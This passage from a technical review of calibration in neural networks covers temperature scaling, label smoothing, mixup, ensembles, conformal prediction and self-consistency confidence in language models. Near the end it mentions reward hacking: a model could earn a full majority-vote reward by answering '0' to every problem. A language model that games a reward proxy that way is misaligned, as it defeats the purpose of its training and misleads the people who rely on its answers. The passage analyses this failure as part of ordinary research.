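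Both methods were also tested on distinguishing handwritten digits from pictures of clothing. An ordinary residual network already had an AUROC of 0.99, and neither method changed it. On VGG-16, an older design without residual layers, the skip connection raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 1.00. Spectral normalisation lowered the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.84 (0.93 with the skip connection) on a second task, which was to tell ambiguous digits from clear ones by the entropy of the prediction. A two-sided limit is therefore one way to preserve useful distinctions, but a network may already have them in an earlier layer.

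### Smoothness in the weights

A Lipschitz constant bounds how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, with the weights fixed. Researchers also study smoothness with respect to the weights, with the data fixed. The sharpness of the training loss is its curvature in the direction where it bends most. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, but the network can still respond sharply to changes in its input.

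Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, tracked sharpness and ECE as they trained small networks on CIFAR-10. On the training images, both started low, rose and then fell together. The table gives their correlation over training, averaged over four learning rates.

| Optimiser | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.84 | 0.97 |
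| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

SAM looks for weights around which the loss stays low. AdamW adapts the step size for each weight, and Muon evens out the size of its steps in different directions. In networks trained with AdamW or Muon, sharpness barely predicts calibration on new images.

The explanation runs through the margin $m$, here the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. Morosini and colleagues prove that with $K$ classes,

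$$\mathrm{ECE} \le (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-m}\big],$$

and that the same average limits the sharpness, provided the logits don't respond too strongly to changes in the weights. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the average also gives a lower limit on ECE. At that point ECE on the training images is just the average shortfall from full confidence. Growing margins reduce this shortfall and flatten the loss at the same time.

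This makes low ECE on training images a poor sign of calibration elsewhere, since a network reaches it by assigning high confidence to answers it has memorised. The theorem doesn't help much on test images either, because every wrong answer has a negative margin and contributes a term greater than 1 to the average. With ten classes and 20% wrong answers, the upper limit on ECE is at least 1.8, but ECE can never exceed 1.

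A correlation between sharpness and ECE during training also does not show that flatter networks are better calibrated. SAM kept sharpness lower than ordinary training did, but its ECE on training images peaked at about the same level. ECE peaked much lower with Muon and with a method that removes the steepest directions from each step. Morosini and colleagues conclude that avoiding steep directions matters more for calibration than ending in a flat region.

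On test images the order was different. In a second experiment, with deeper networks and the ordinary loss, SAM had an ECE of 2.0%, compared with 6.1% for AdamW, 6.5% for Muon and 8.1% for stochastic gradient descent. The case against flat minima therefore applies only to training images. Morosini and colleagues also cite mixed evidence from other work. In one study SAM generally reduced overconfidence, while in another sharpness did not reliably predict calibration across designs and optimisers.

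Their own remedy, CalMO, again targets smoothness in the input. It adds two penalties to the log loss: the consistency loss of TRADES and the squared slope of the margin with respect to the image. The second penalty is a soft, local version of a Lipschitz limit. The table gives test results in percent, with the ordinary loss first and CalMO second. Average confidence is again estimated as accuracy plus ECE.

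| Optimiser | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 75.2, 80.1 | 8.1, 5.6 | 83.3, 85.7 |
| AdamW | 80.7, 83.2 | 6.1, 4.5 | 86.8, 87.7 |
| Muon | 80.3, 81.7 | 6.5, 1.9 | 86.8, 83.6 |
| SAM | 85.0, 85.2 | 2.0, 1.7 | 87.0, 86.9 |

Expected calibration error fell with every optimiser, although the change for SAM was smaller than the variation between runs. Confidence fell clearly only with Muon. With stochastic gradient descent and AdamW, accuracy rose more than confidence did, so most of the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy.

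## Softened labels, mixed inputs and what rescaling can repair

Temperature scaling removed most of the differences in ECE between the methods that Horowitz and Gal compared, although NeSCal kept some of its advantage in log loss. It therefore helps to know what a quick correction after training could have achieved before crediting a training method with better confidence estimates.

A network's confidence can be too high or too low on average, as when it assigns 0.95 to every answer but gets only 85% of them right. It can also rank answers wrongly, with some wrong answers given higher confidence than right ones. Temperature scaling corrects the average level but leaves most ranking errors in place.

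Calibration errors and ranking errors are independent. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical network that computes the true probabilities but reports each one raised to the power of 1,000. It would report 0.37 for an answer that is right 99.9% of the time and 0.00004 for one that is right 99% of the time. The network would be terribly calibrated but would still rank its answers perfectly by how likely they are to be right.

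### What one temperature can change

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap $g$ between the two logits:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-g/T)}.$$

With two classes, a larger gap gives higher confidence at every temperature, so temperature scaling never changes how the examples rank by confidence. With more classes, it can change that ranking, but it still never changes the predicted class. The table shows four predictions among three classes.

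| Answer | Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 6, 0, 0 | 0.995 | 0.909 |
| Right | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987 | 0.859 |
| Right | 3, 0, 0 | 0.909 | 0.691 |
| Wrong | 9, 7, 0 | 0.881 | 0.725 |

Three of the four answers are right. With all four in one bin, raising the temperature to 2 cuts ECE from 0.193 to 0.046, because average confidence falls from 0.943 to 0.796. But the wrong answer now has higher confidence than the third right answer, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.67. The wrong answer has one close rival, while the third right answer has two distant ones. A higher temperature gives probability to every rival, so an answer with several distant rivals can lose more confidence than an answer with one close rival.

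### Label smoothing

Label smoothing lowers confidence during training by changing the targets. With $K$ classes and a smoothing amount $\varepsilon$, the target for class $k$ on an example with label $y$ is

$$t_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, label smoothing sets the target to 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for every other class. A network can only match an ordinary target of 1 if the gap between the true class's logit and the others is infinite, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. It matches the smoothed targets at a gap of about 4.5, and widening the gap further raises the loss.

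Label smoothing helps an overconfident network, as in Horowitz and Gal's experiments on CIFAR-100, but can harm one that is already well calibrated. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) found in *On Mixup Training* that smoothing of 0.1 raised the ECE of a small residual network on CIFAR-10 from 2.3% to 8.9%. The network was right on 95.5% of test images, so an average confidence of about 87% would explain the higher ECE.

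Park, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness*, trace the lower confidence to the length of the network's feature vectors. If $f$ is the feature vector for an image and $w_k$ holds the output layer's weights for class $k$, the logit is

$$z_k = \|w_k\|\,\|f\|\cos\theta_k + b_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors and $b_k$ is a constant that is usually close to zero. Label smoothing makes the feature vectors shorter. Halving their length halves every logit, which has the same effect as a temperature of 2. If training shortened all feature vectors by the same factor, an engineer could get the same confidence from an ordinary network with temperature scaling. Xia and colleagues show that label smoothing also changes the ranking, which temperature scaling would mostly leave alone.

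### The cost in selective classification

In selective classification, a system accepts answers whose confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of answers it accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. Risk at a given coverage depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so lowering every confidence by the same amount does no harm if the operator lowers the threshold to match.

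Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer on ImageNet, and a segmentation network that classifies every pixel of street scenes on Cityscapes, varying only the amount of label smoothing for each. Smoothing sometimes improved accuracy when the system accepted every answer. As coverage fell, the smoothed networks became worse than the ordinary ones, and more smoothing did more damage. At a permitted risk of 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed network had coverage close to zero.

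In one street scene, an ordinary and a smoothed network both labelled part of the pavement as road, but the ordinary network assigned that label much lower confidence. Smaller experiments on CIFAR-100, film reviews and two tabular datasets showed the same pattern, though the effect was weaker on the tabular data.

The damage grew when the test images differed from the training images. Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and accepted the 10% of answers with the highest confidence. The table gives the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong, with the columns for all images calculated from error counts.

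| Smoothing | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, sketches | ResNet-50, all | Vision Transformer, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 17.8 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 24.1 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 27.4 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

Label smoothing of 0.1 nearly tripled the ResNet-50's error rate among its most confident answers. The number of those answers that were for sketches also rose, from 1,148 to 1,666, although the network was much less accurate on sketches.

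### Why smoothing disturbs the order

This result is surprising because smoothing the true probabilities does not change their order. If an answer is right with probability $a$, the smoothed target is on average $(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon/K$, which still rises with $a$. A network that fitted these targets perfectly would therefore rank its answers perfectly. Xia and colleagues propose an explanation based on networks fitting some inputs better than others.

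Let $\pi_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ and $p_k$ the network's. The derivatives of the expected loss with respect to the logit $z_k$ are

$$p_k - \pi_k \ \text{ for ordinary training}, \qquad p_k - (1-\varepsilon)\pi_k - \frac{\varepsilon}{K} \ \text{ with smoothing}.$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves $\varepsilon(\pi_k - 1/K)$. This is the extra downward push that smoothing adds. For the predicted class, $\pi_k$ is the correctness probability, so the push on the top logit is

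$$\varepsilon\left(a - \frac1K\right).$$

Suppose a network has ten classes, uses label smoothing of 0.1 and assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of two answers. One is right 95% of the time and the other 30% of the time. Smoothing exerts a downward push of 0.085 on the reliable answer's logit, about four times the push of 0.02 on the unreliable answer's logit.

This calculation describes a single moment in training, not the finished network. The ordinary loss also pushes down the confidence of the unreliable answer, and with enough capacity and data it would restore the right order. Still, measurements on test images are consistent with the calculation. Among answers with the same confidence, wrong answers tended to have a larger top logit than right ones in the smoothed networks, while the two groups had similar top logits in ordinary networks.

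The top logit therefore contains information about errors that the softmax discards, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logit normalisation, a correction introduced by Cattelan and Silva, uses this information:

1. Subtract the average logit from all the logits.
2. Divide each result by the $p$-norm of the logit vector, $\big(\sum_k |z_k|^p\big)^{1/p}$.
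3. Use the largest normalised logit as the score for accepting or rejecting the answer.
4. Choose $p$, from 1 to 8, by selective classification on held-out labelled data.

Suppose there are 1,000 classes and all but two logits are close to zero. If the top two are 10 and 8, the confidence is 0.85, and with $p=5$ the normalised score is 0.945. If they are 14 and 12, the confidence rises slightly to 0.88, but the score falls to 0.927. The correction therefore ranks answers with an unusually large top logit lower, and in a smoothed network such answers are more often wrong.

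In the tests by Xia and colleagues, normalisation brought the risk of smoothed networks close to that of ordinary ones at each level of coverage and kept any gain in accuracy. It hardly changed the ordinary networks, as expected if their top logits carry no extra information. Normalisation sometimes failed on street scenes, where some large misclassified areas kept a high score. The score is also not a probability, so calibrated confidence requires fitting a second correction that turns scores into frequencies.

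Many published ImageNet networks use label smoothing, including ConvNeXt. Hekler and colleagues measured underconfidence in ConvNeXt, and the smoothing may account for part of it. Xia and colleagues suggest that label smoothing also explains why some very accurate networks did poorly in earlier tests of selective classification.

### Mixup

Mixup softens labels too, but ties the softening to the input. It blends two randomly chosen training examples and their labels in the same proportion:

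$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

If a blended image is 70% husky and 30% lorry, its target is 0.7 for "husky" and 0.3 for "lorry". Training on such targets encourages the output to change gradually as one image turns into another, which is a kind of prediction stability along the line between two training inputs. For each blend, the method draws the mixing proportion $\lambda$ from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. When $\alpha$ is small, most blends consist almost entirely of one image. When $\alpha = 1$, every proportion is equally likely, and the larger of the two label weights averages 0.75.

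Thulasidasan and colleagues were the first to study how this affects confidence. They found better calibration than with ordinary training on several image datasets, including ImageNet, and on three text datasets, where they blended word representations instead of words. The benefit lasted through 1,000 passes over the training data, but it depended on the strength of the blending, as their results for a small residual network show. All figures are percentages.

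| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 2.3 | 78.3 | 4.9 |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 0.4 or 0.5 | 96.2 | 1.9 | 79.6 | 3.5 |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 1 | 96.0 | 10.0 | 79.5 | 9.1 |
| Label smoothing, 0.1 | 95.5 | 8.9 | 79.1 | 6.6 |

Stronger mixup gave almost the same accuracy but made the networks underconfident. Their calibration error was more than four times as high as with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and nearly twice as high on CIFAR-100.

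Either the blended images or the blended labels could produce the improvement. When Thulasidasan and colleagues blended the images but kept the label of the nearer one, most of the benefit disappeared, and they concluded that hard labels contribute to overconfidence. But in later tests by Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), reported in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, blending only the images lowered ECE on CIFAR-10 from 3.7% to 1.9%, while blending the labels too, at $\alpha = 1$, raised it to 12.3%. On CIFAR-100, blending only the images lowered ECE from 13.0% to between 8% and 11%, and full mixup at $\alpha = 0.1$ lowered it to 3.1%. So blending images can help on its own, and blending labels as well lowers confidence further, by an amount that may be too small or too large.

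### Mixup after temperature scaling

If mixup mainly lowers the level of confidence, temperature scaling should remove much of its advantage. Bouniot and colleagues cite a 2023 observation by Wang and others that mixup can look worse when the comparison includes temperature scaling, and they found the same in their own measurements. The table gives ECE in percent for a ResNet-101, before and after temperature scaling. RegMixup adds the mixup loss to the ordinary training loss instead of replacing it.

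| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.30, 0.58 | 14.33, 1.82 | 4.03, 1.62 |
| Mixup | 2.20, 1.47 | 5.77, 2.58 | 5.49, 1.93 |
| RegMixup | 1.64, 1.27 | 6.72, 2.66 | 10.19, 0.84 |
| Similarity-based mixup | 2.20, 0.47 | 2.23, 1.11 | 3.04, 1.06 |

Before temperature scaling, models trained with mixup had a much lower ECE than ordinarily trained models on both CIFAR datasets. After scaling, they had a higher ECE on all three datasets. The remaining error varies with confidence, so mixup seems to leave some confidence levels too high and others too low.

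Mixup was still 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training in these tests, and the differences in ECE after scaling were below one percentage point. In a separate comparison without scaling, weak mixup cut log loss on CIFAR-100 by 22%. Someone who needs the best predictions may therefore still prefer mixup, though an ordinary network with a fitted temperature would do well if only the match between confidence and accuracy matters.

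The last row of the table shows that the remaining error is not inherent in blending. Bouniot and colleagues argue that it comes partly from blends with the wrong label. A point halfway between two images of different classes may look like a third class or like nothing at all. When classes curve around each other, even a blend of two examples from the same class can fall among examples of another. Bouniot and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong label has a lower limit that grows with the distance between the classes. Calibration was better when they blended only pairs closer than the median distance than when they blended only pairs farther apart.

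Discarding distant pairs would lose useful variety, so their method changes the strength of the blend instead:

1. Pair each example in a batch with another at random.
2. Measure the distance between their features, relative to the average for the batch.
3. Choose a large Beta parameter for close pairs, which makes even blends likely, and a small one for distant pairs, which keeps most blends nearly pure.
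4. Blend the images and labels in the proportion drawn.

After temperature scaling, this method had a lower ECE than ordinary training on all three datasets, and higher accuracy. Like NeSCal, it assumes that similar inputs should have similar predictions, but it uses the labels to determine the predictions for inputs between them.

### Ensembles of softened networks

Averaging the predictions of several networks usually lowers confidence, and so does mixup. Either can correct an overconfident network, but using both can overcorrect it and make it underconfident. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) tested this combination in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*. They used ensembles of four wide residual networks, either trained separately or built with BatchEnsemble, which takes fewer resources because the four members share most of their weights. The table gives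 ECE in percent on ordinary test images before the comma and on artificially corrupted ones after it.

| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.8, 9.8 | 2.1, 13.8 |
| Separate networks with mixup | 6.2, 8.0 | 9.4, 8.9 |
| Separate networks with selective mixup | 1.9, 4.4 | 5.2, 8.6 |
| BatchEnsemble | 1.8, 12.9 | 2.8, 19.1 |
| BatchEnsemble with mixup | 6.4, 9.3 | 9.7, 8.8 |
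| BatchEnsemble with selective mixup | 1.2, 9.7 | 2.3, 8.9 |

Mixup made every ensemble more accurate, but it raised ECE three- to eightfold on ordinary test images. The mixup ensembles were more underconfident than a single mixup network. Label smoothing had the same effect in ensembles, particularly at amounts of 0.2 and above. On ImageNet, adding mixup to BatchEnsemble raised ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

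Mixup lowered ECE on corrupted images because the underconfidence it causes offsets the overconfidence caused by corruption. A low ECE on corrupted images can therefore result from two opposite errors cancelling out, and need not mean that the network detected that the images were harder to classify.

Wen and colleagues' remedy, selective mixup in the table, applies mixup only to classes on which the ensemble is overconfident. After each pass through the training data, they compare confidence with accuracy for each class on held-out images and switch mixup on or off for that class in the next pass. Cats and dogs received mixup in more than 80% of passes, and cars and ships in fewer than 10%. Selective mixup fixed the problem for BatchEnsemble and reduced it for separate networks.

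Wen and colleagues also tested AugMix, which distorts images in several ways without changing their labels and adds a consistency loss based on the JS divergence. They argue that AugMix can be combined with ensembles without harming calibration because it does not soften labels. The CIFAR-10 results were consistent with this, as adding AugMix to an ensemble of separate networks lowered its ECE from 0.8% to 0.6%. But on CIFAR-100 the ensemble's ECE rose from 2.1% to 5.1%, so avoiding soft labels did not guarantee good calibration. On corrupted images, AugMix cut ECE by at least half on both datasets.

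When an ensemble is underconfident overall, a single temperature fitted to its averaged predictions can correct much of the error, as Rahaman and Thiery proposed in 2020. Fitting a temperature to each member separately would not be enough, because averaging calibrated members can make the ensemble underconfident again.

### When classes overlap

The comparison after temperature scaling used datasets in which a photograph almost always has one correct label. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, study data in which the same input can belong to either of two classes. They prove that temperature scaling fails on such data for a broad set of networks, even if the engineer knows the true probabilities when choosing the temperature.

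The proof assumes that the network fits every training label with high confidence and that its logits change little in a small neighbourhood around each training example. The first property is common in practice. On CIFAR-10 training images, a network that Chidambaram and Ge trained had an average top logit of 14.6 and an average second logit of 0.4. The second is a form of prediction stability under small changes to the input. Together, these properties cause the failure. Where two classes overlap, some training examples have one label and some have the other, and the network predicts each example's label with high confidence. A new input close to one of these examples gets the same confident prediction, although both classes are equally likely.

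Suppose there are 100 classes. Half of all images are clear, and the other half are equally likely to be a husky or a wolf. The network gives every image one very large logit and 99 equal small ones. It is right on all the clear images and half of the ambiguous ones, or 75% overall. Temperature scaling can reduce its confidence to 0.75 on every image, which makes the ECE zero. But its confidence should be 1 on a clear image and 0.5 on an ambiguous one. The other plausible class for an ambiguous image should also get 0.5, but it gets only about 0.0025, because the remaining 0.25 is split equally among 99 classes.

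No temperature can fix this, because the logits look the same on clear and ambiguous images and do not single out the second plausible class. Chidambaram and Ge measure the error of the whole probability vector by its KL divergence from the truth. For $K$ classes and an overlap $o$ between neighbouring classes, the error after the best possible scaling is at least proportional to

$$\left(o - \frac1K\right)\log K.$$

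With a fixed overlap and many classes, the scaled network's error grows at the same rate as the error of a network that gives every class equal probability. This limit does not apply when the overlap is tiny.

Mixup can help because it also trains the network on points between the training examples. Where huskies and wolves lie close together, their blends have mixed labels, so the network can no longer be confident in a neighbourhood around each example. Chidambaram and Ge prove that a modified form of mixup can calibrate well on some of the data for which temperature scaling fails. Their version blends $d+1$ nearby examples at a time for inputs with $d$ numbers, because lines between pairs have no volume in more than one dimension. A small colour picture from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers, so each blend would need 3,073 pictures. They conjecture that two are enough for real networks, but their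 theorem does not cover that case.

Their experiments used ordinary mixup. When they created class overlap by giving some training images random labels, mixup was much better calibrated than ordinary training on several measures. This is compatible with the results of Bouniot and colleagues. When almost every image has one correct label, the main problem with an ordinary network is its level of confidence, which a temperature can correct. If classes overlap, the network also has to learn which inputs are ambiguous, which it can do only through training.

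### Rescaling after the data change

An engineer fits a temperature to one set of data and then uses it on all later data. To see what can go wrong, consider two networks that each choose between two classes. Both are right on 90% of clean images and 70% of foggy ones. The ordinary network has a logit gap of 4 on every clean image, and the network trained on soft labels has a gap of 1.5. Fog reduces both gaps by a quarter. The best temperatures for clean images are 1.82 for the ordinary network and 0.68 for the one trained on soft labels.

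| Network | Clean, before scaling | Clean, after | Foggy, before | Foggy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 90% | 95% | 84% |
| Soft labels | 82% | 90% | 75% | 84% |

After rescaling, both networks are calibrated on clean images but overconfident by 14 points on foggy ones. This is an improvement for the ordinary network, which had been overconfident by 25 points on foggy images, but it makes calibration on those images worse for the network trained with soft labels, whose underconfidence had offset most of the fog's effect. Whether to rescale such a network therefore depends on the images it will be used on.

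Experiments also show that the benefit of temperature scaling does not reliably persist when the data or the network changes. When Wen and colleagues added temperature scaling to their selective mixup ensembles, ECE improved further on ordinary test images but not on corrupted ones. They note that Ovadia and others found in 2019 that temperature scaling's benefits do not extend to shifted data. If the network keeps changing, as in the test-time adaptation that Nam and colleagues studied, a temperature fitted in advance can be far from the right value.

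Mixup without scaling gives a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than ordinary training on corrupted images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Bouniot and colleagues measured an ECE of 21.8% with ordinary training, 14.3% with mixup and 6.9% with their similarity-based version. Accuracy also rose, from 72% to 77% and 79% respectively, which accounts for a good part of the drop in ECE. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen to be difficult, every method they tested had an ECE above 34%.

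Unfamiliar inputs are a harder case because every answer the network can give is wrong. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained networks on STL-10 and used the networks' confidence to distinguish STL-10 images from images of unfamiliar ImageNet classes and from random noise. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | Unfamiliar classes | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary training with temperature scaling | 0.56 | 0.54 |
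| Mixup | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Temperature scaling lowered confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar images and made them harder to tell apart. The loss of separation is surprisingly large, because a single temperature would have to change the confidence ranking of a great many images to cause it. The test also covers only one network design. Mixup's advantage was small on real photographs and large on noise.

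### Conformal prediction

Another way to use an imperfect network is to report a set of answers instead of a single answer with a probability. The split conformal method that produces intervals for house prices also works for classes. For a target of 90%:

1. Set aside 999 labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score, equal to one minus the probability that the network assigned to its true class.
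3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new input, report every class whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

The guarantee depends on the 999 examples and the new one being exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The score of the new example's true class is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The chance that it is among the 900 lowest is 90%, and ties can only raise that chance, so the reported set contains the true class at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the network's probabilities are wrong.

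Poor probabilities instead make the sets larger. The table compares three networks with an ECE of zero, again using 100 classes. Half the images are clear, and each of the others is equally likely to show a husky or a wolf.

| Probabilities | Set for a clear image | Set for an ambiguous image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on a clear image; 0.5 and 0.5 on an ambiguous one | 1 class | 2 classes |
| 0.75 for the top class, 0.25 for one plausible rival | 2 classes | 2 classes |
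| 0.75 for the top class, the rest shared equally | 100 classes | 100 classes |

All three networks meet the 90% target. The one in the middle row does not distinguish clear images from ambiguous ones, so it adds an unnecessary second answer to every clear image. The network in the last row is the one that temperature scaling could not repair. Its top class is right only 75% of the time, and it gives the other 99 classes the same probability, so it can reach 90% only by listing every class, which makes the set useless.

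Conformal prediction corrects the level of confidence but keeps the network's ranking of its predictions. With two classes, applying temperature scaling first does not change the prediction sets, because it preserves the order of all the scores. With more classes, it can change them somewhat. A method that improves the ranking, such as logit normalisation for a network trained with label smoothing, could make the sets smaller.

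The guarantee holds only on average over inputs, so the prediction sets can still omit the true class too often on hard images. This is more likely when a network gives easy and hard images similar probabilities, because the same threshold then produces similar sets for both.

When the data change, the new example no longer comes from the same distribution as the 999 old ones, and the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose sets with a single class reach the target on clean images. If fog lowers the network's accuracy to 70% but doesn't change its probabilities, the sets still contain one class but are right only 70% of the time, and users can't detect the drop from the size of the sets. A new sample of labelled foggy images would restore the guarantee, but the sets would be larger.

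## Language models trained to agree with themselves

Users can estimate a language model's confidence without the labelled examples that temperature scaling and conformal prediction need. The model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a user can ask the same question many times and count how often an answer recurs. An answer that appears in 18 of 20 attempts is more likely to be right than one that appears in six. Some training methods now reward models for this agreement, after which the count may no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

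### Counting how often an answer recurs

Let $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T$ be a model's answers to $T$ versions of a question. The agreement on answer $k$ is the share of versions that receive it:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_t = k].$$

The versions can be repeated samples from one wording, several wordings, or altered copies of an image. Each choice measures how stable predictions are under a different kind of change.

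Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Calibration*, tested the idea on image classification. They made 100 altered copies of every CIFAR-10 test image and replaced a ResNet-50's confidence with its agreement across the copies. When they used only the crops and flips the network had seen in training, ECE fell well below that of the original confidence. Slight colour changes lowered it further, below the level temperature scaling reached. But once the colour changes passed a strength of 0.1 on their scale, accuracy declined and ECE rose sharply. Adding blur also made both worse.

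A simple case shows why the strength matters. Suppose each image is a single number, with huskies spread around +1 and wolves around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier answers "husky" for every positive number. The table compares the true probability that this answer is right with how often the classifier's answers agree across copies of the image with added Gaussian noise.

| Image value | Correctness probability | Agreement, noise 0.1 | Agreement, noise 0.85 | Agreement, noise 5 |
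|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

Agreement is well calibrated at one noise level, overconfident below it and underconfident above it. Finding that level without the true probabilities takes labelled data, as fitting a temperature does. Tao and colleagues suggest avoiding the search by using only the alterations from training. This worked on CIFAR-10, but those alterations might not be the right strength elsewhere.

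Tao and colleagues also propose a version that needs less compute, which adds noise to the logits and counts how often the top class stays on top. This version doesn't test whether the network is stable when its input changes. With two classes, the count depends only on the gap between the logits, so apart from sampling noise it ranks answers exactly as the original confidence did. The method works much like temperature scaling, and they choose the noise strength by minimising ECE on a validation set.

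Their definition of calibration is harder to accept because it doesn't use labels. They call a model perfectly calibrated if its confidence equals its agreement over suitable copies, so a network that gave every image the same answer with full confidence would qualify.

### A test on factual knowledge

In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) measured how much a language model's predictions agree across different wordings of the same fact. Their test covers 7,731 facts, such as where a person died, each with a list of possible answers and five sentence templates. For each template, they inserted every candidate answer, scored the full sentence by its probability under the model, and used a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities for the answers.

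They compared several ways to get a confidence estimate from these numbers. One uses the top probability from a single wording. Another, the plain count, uses the fraction of the five wordings that agree. A third, the weighted count, adds up the model's probabilities on the wordings that agree and divides by five. If four wordings agree with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the plain count gives 0.8 and the weighted count gives 0.6.

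The table shows the Brier score for five models. The last two columns give a version of ECE with equal numbers of predictions in each bin. Kissling and colleagues did not compute it for the plain count, which can take only a few values.

| Model | Brier, one wording | Brier, plain count | Brier, weighted count | Calibration error, one wording | Calibration error, weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
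| OPT 125M | 0.241 | 0.273 | 0.130 | 0.299 | 0.116 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.387 | 0.265 | 0.162 | 0.482 | 0.165 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.133 | 0.124 | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.042 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.130 | 0.110 | 0.076 | 0.086 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.095 | 0.114 | 0.034 |

The weighted count had a lower Brier score than a single wording for all 25 models in the results. The plain count was better than a single wording for 19 and worse for six, including all four OPT models. Agreement between wordings is therefore informative, but the best estimate also used the model's own probabilities.

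Part of the improvement may come simply from lowering confidence, since most of these models were overconfident on a single wording. The weighted count lowers confidence because it can never exceed the plain count or the highest probability that went into it. Kissling and colleagues also write that, when they used several wordings, they switched to scoring the answer with the lowest single-wording confidence. That rule would tend to pick more wrong answers and assign them low confidence, which can lower the Brier score without making the model's knowledge more reliable.

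### The argument against rewarding agreement

If agreement predicts correctness, engineers can use it in place of labels. The worry is that doing so destroys the signal. The argument has four steps:

1. Answers that recur are more often right than answers that don't.
2. Training on agreement rewards an answer for recurring, whether or not it is right.
3. Wrong answers therefore come to recur more often.
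4. Agreement therefore becomes a worse guide to which answers are right.

On average, the factual-knowledge test supports the first step, and so does *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The paper split written solutions into steps and checked which candidate answer the model found most probable after each one. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model already favoured the solution's final answer after 82% of the steps in right solutions, compared with 24% in wrong solutions. But a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it however the question is worded, and on hard questions the most common answer can be wrong about half the time.

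The second step follows from how the rewards work. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a question, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes the high-reward answers more likely. If the reward comes from a check against the right answer, researchers call it a verified reward. A majority-vote reward needs no check:

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ is the most common answer in the group,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

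A confidence reward uses the model's probabilities instead. One form is the negative average entropy of the model's predictions over the $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) that it writes:

$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t).$$

Neither formula uses the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could earn the full majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

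Both rewards resemble the hard pseudo-labels and entropy minimisation that researchers use on classifiers. A classifier answers in one step, but a language model can raise its reward by writing better reasoning before answering, so its accuracy has more room to improve.

Accuracy often improves. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, trained models with the entropy reward and no labels. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, went from 76.2% to 82.3% on a set of 500 competition problems and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME, a much harder contest. Only part of the improvement comes from learning to put the answer where the marking program looks for it, since a reward for correct formatting alone brought the same model to 77.4% and 15.6%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems and the only test with separate training questions, the entropy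 reward did no better than the formatting reward. For the other tests, the model trained on the test questions themselves, though without their answers.

### Why the leading answer takes over

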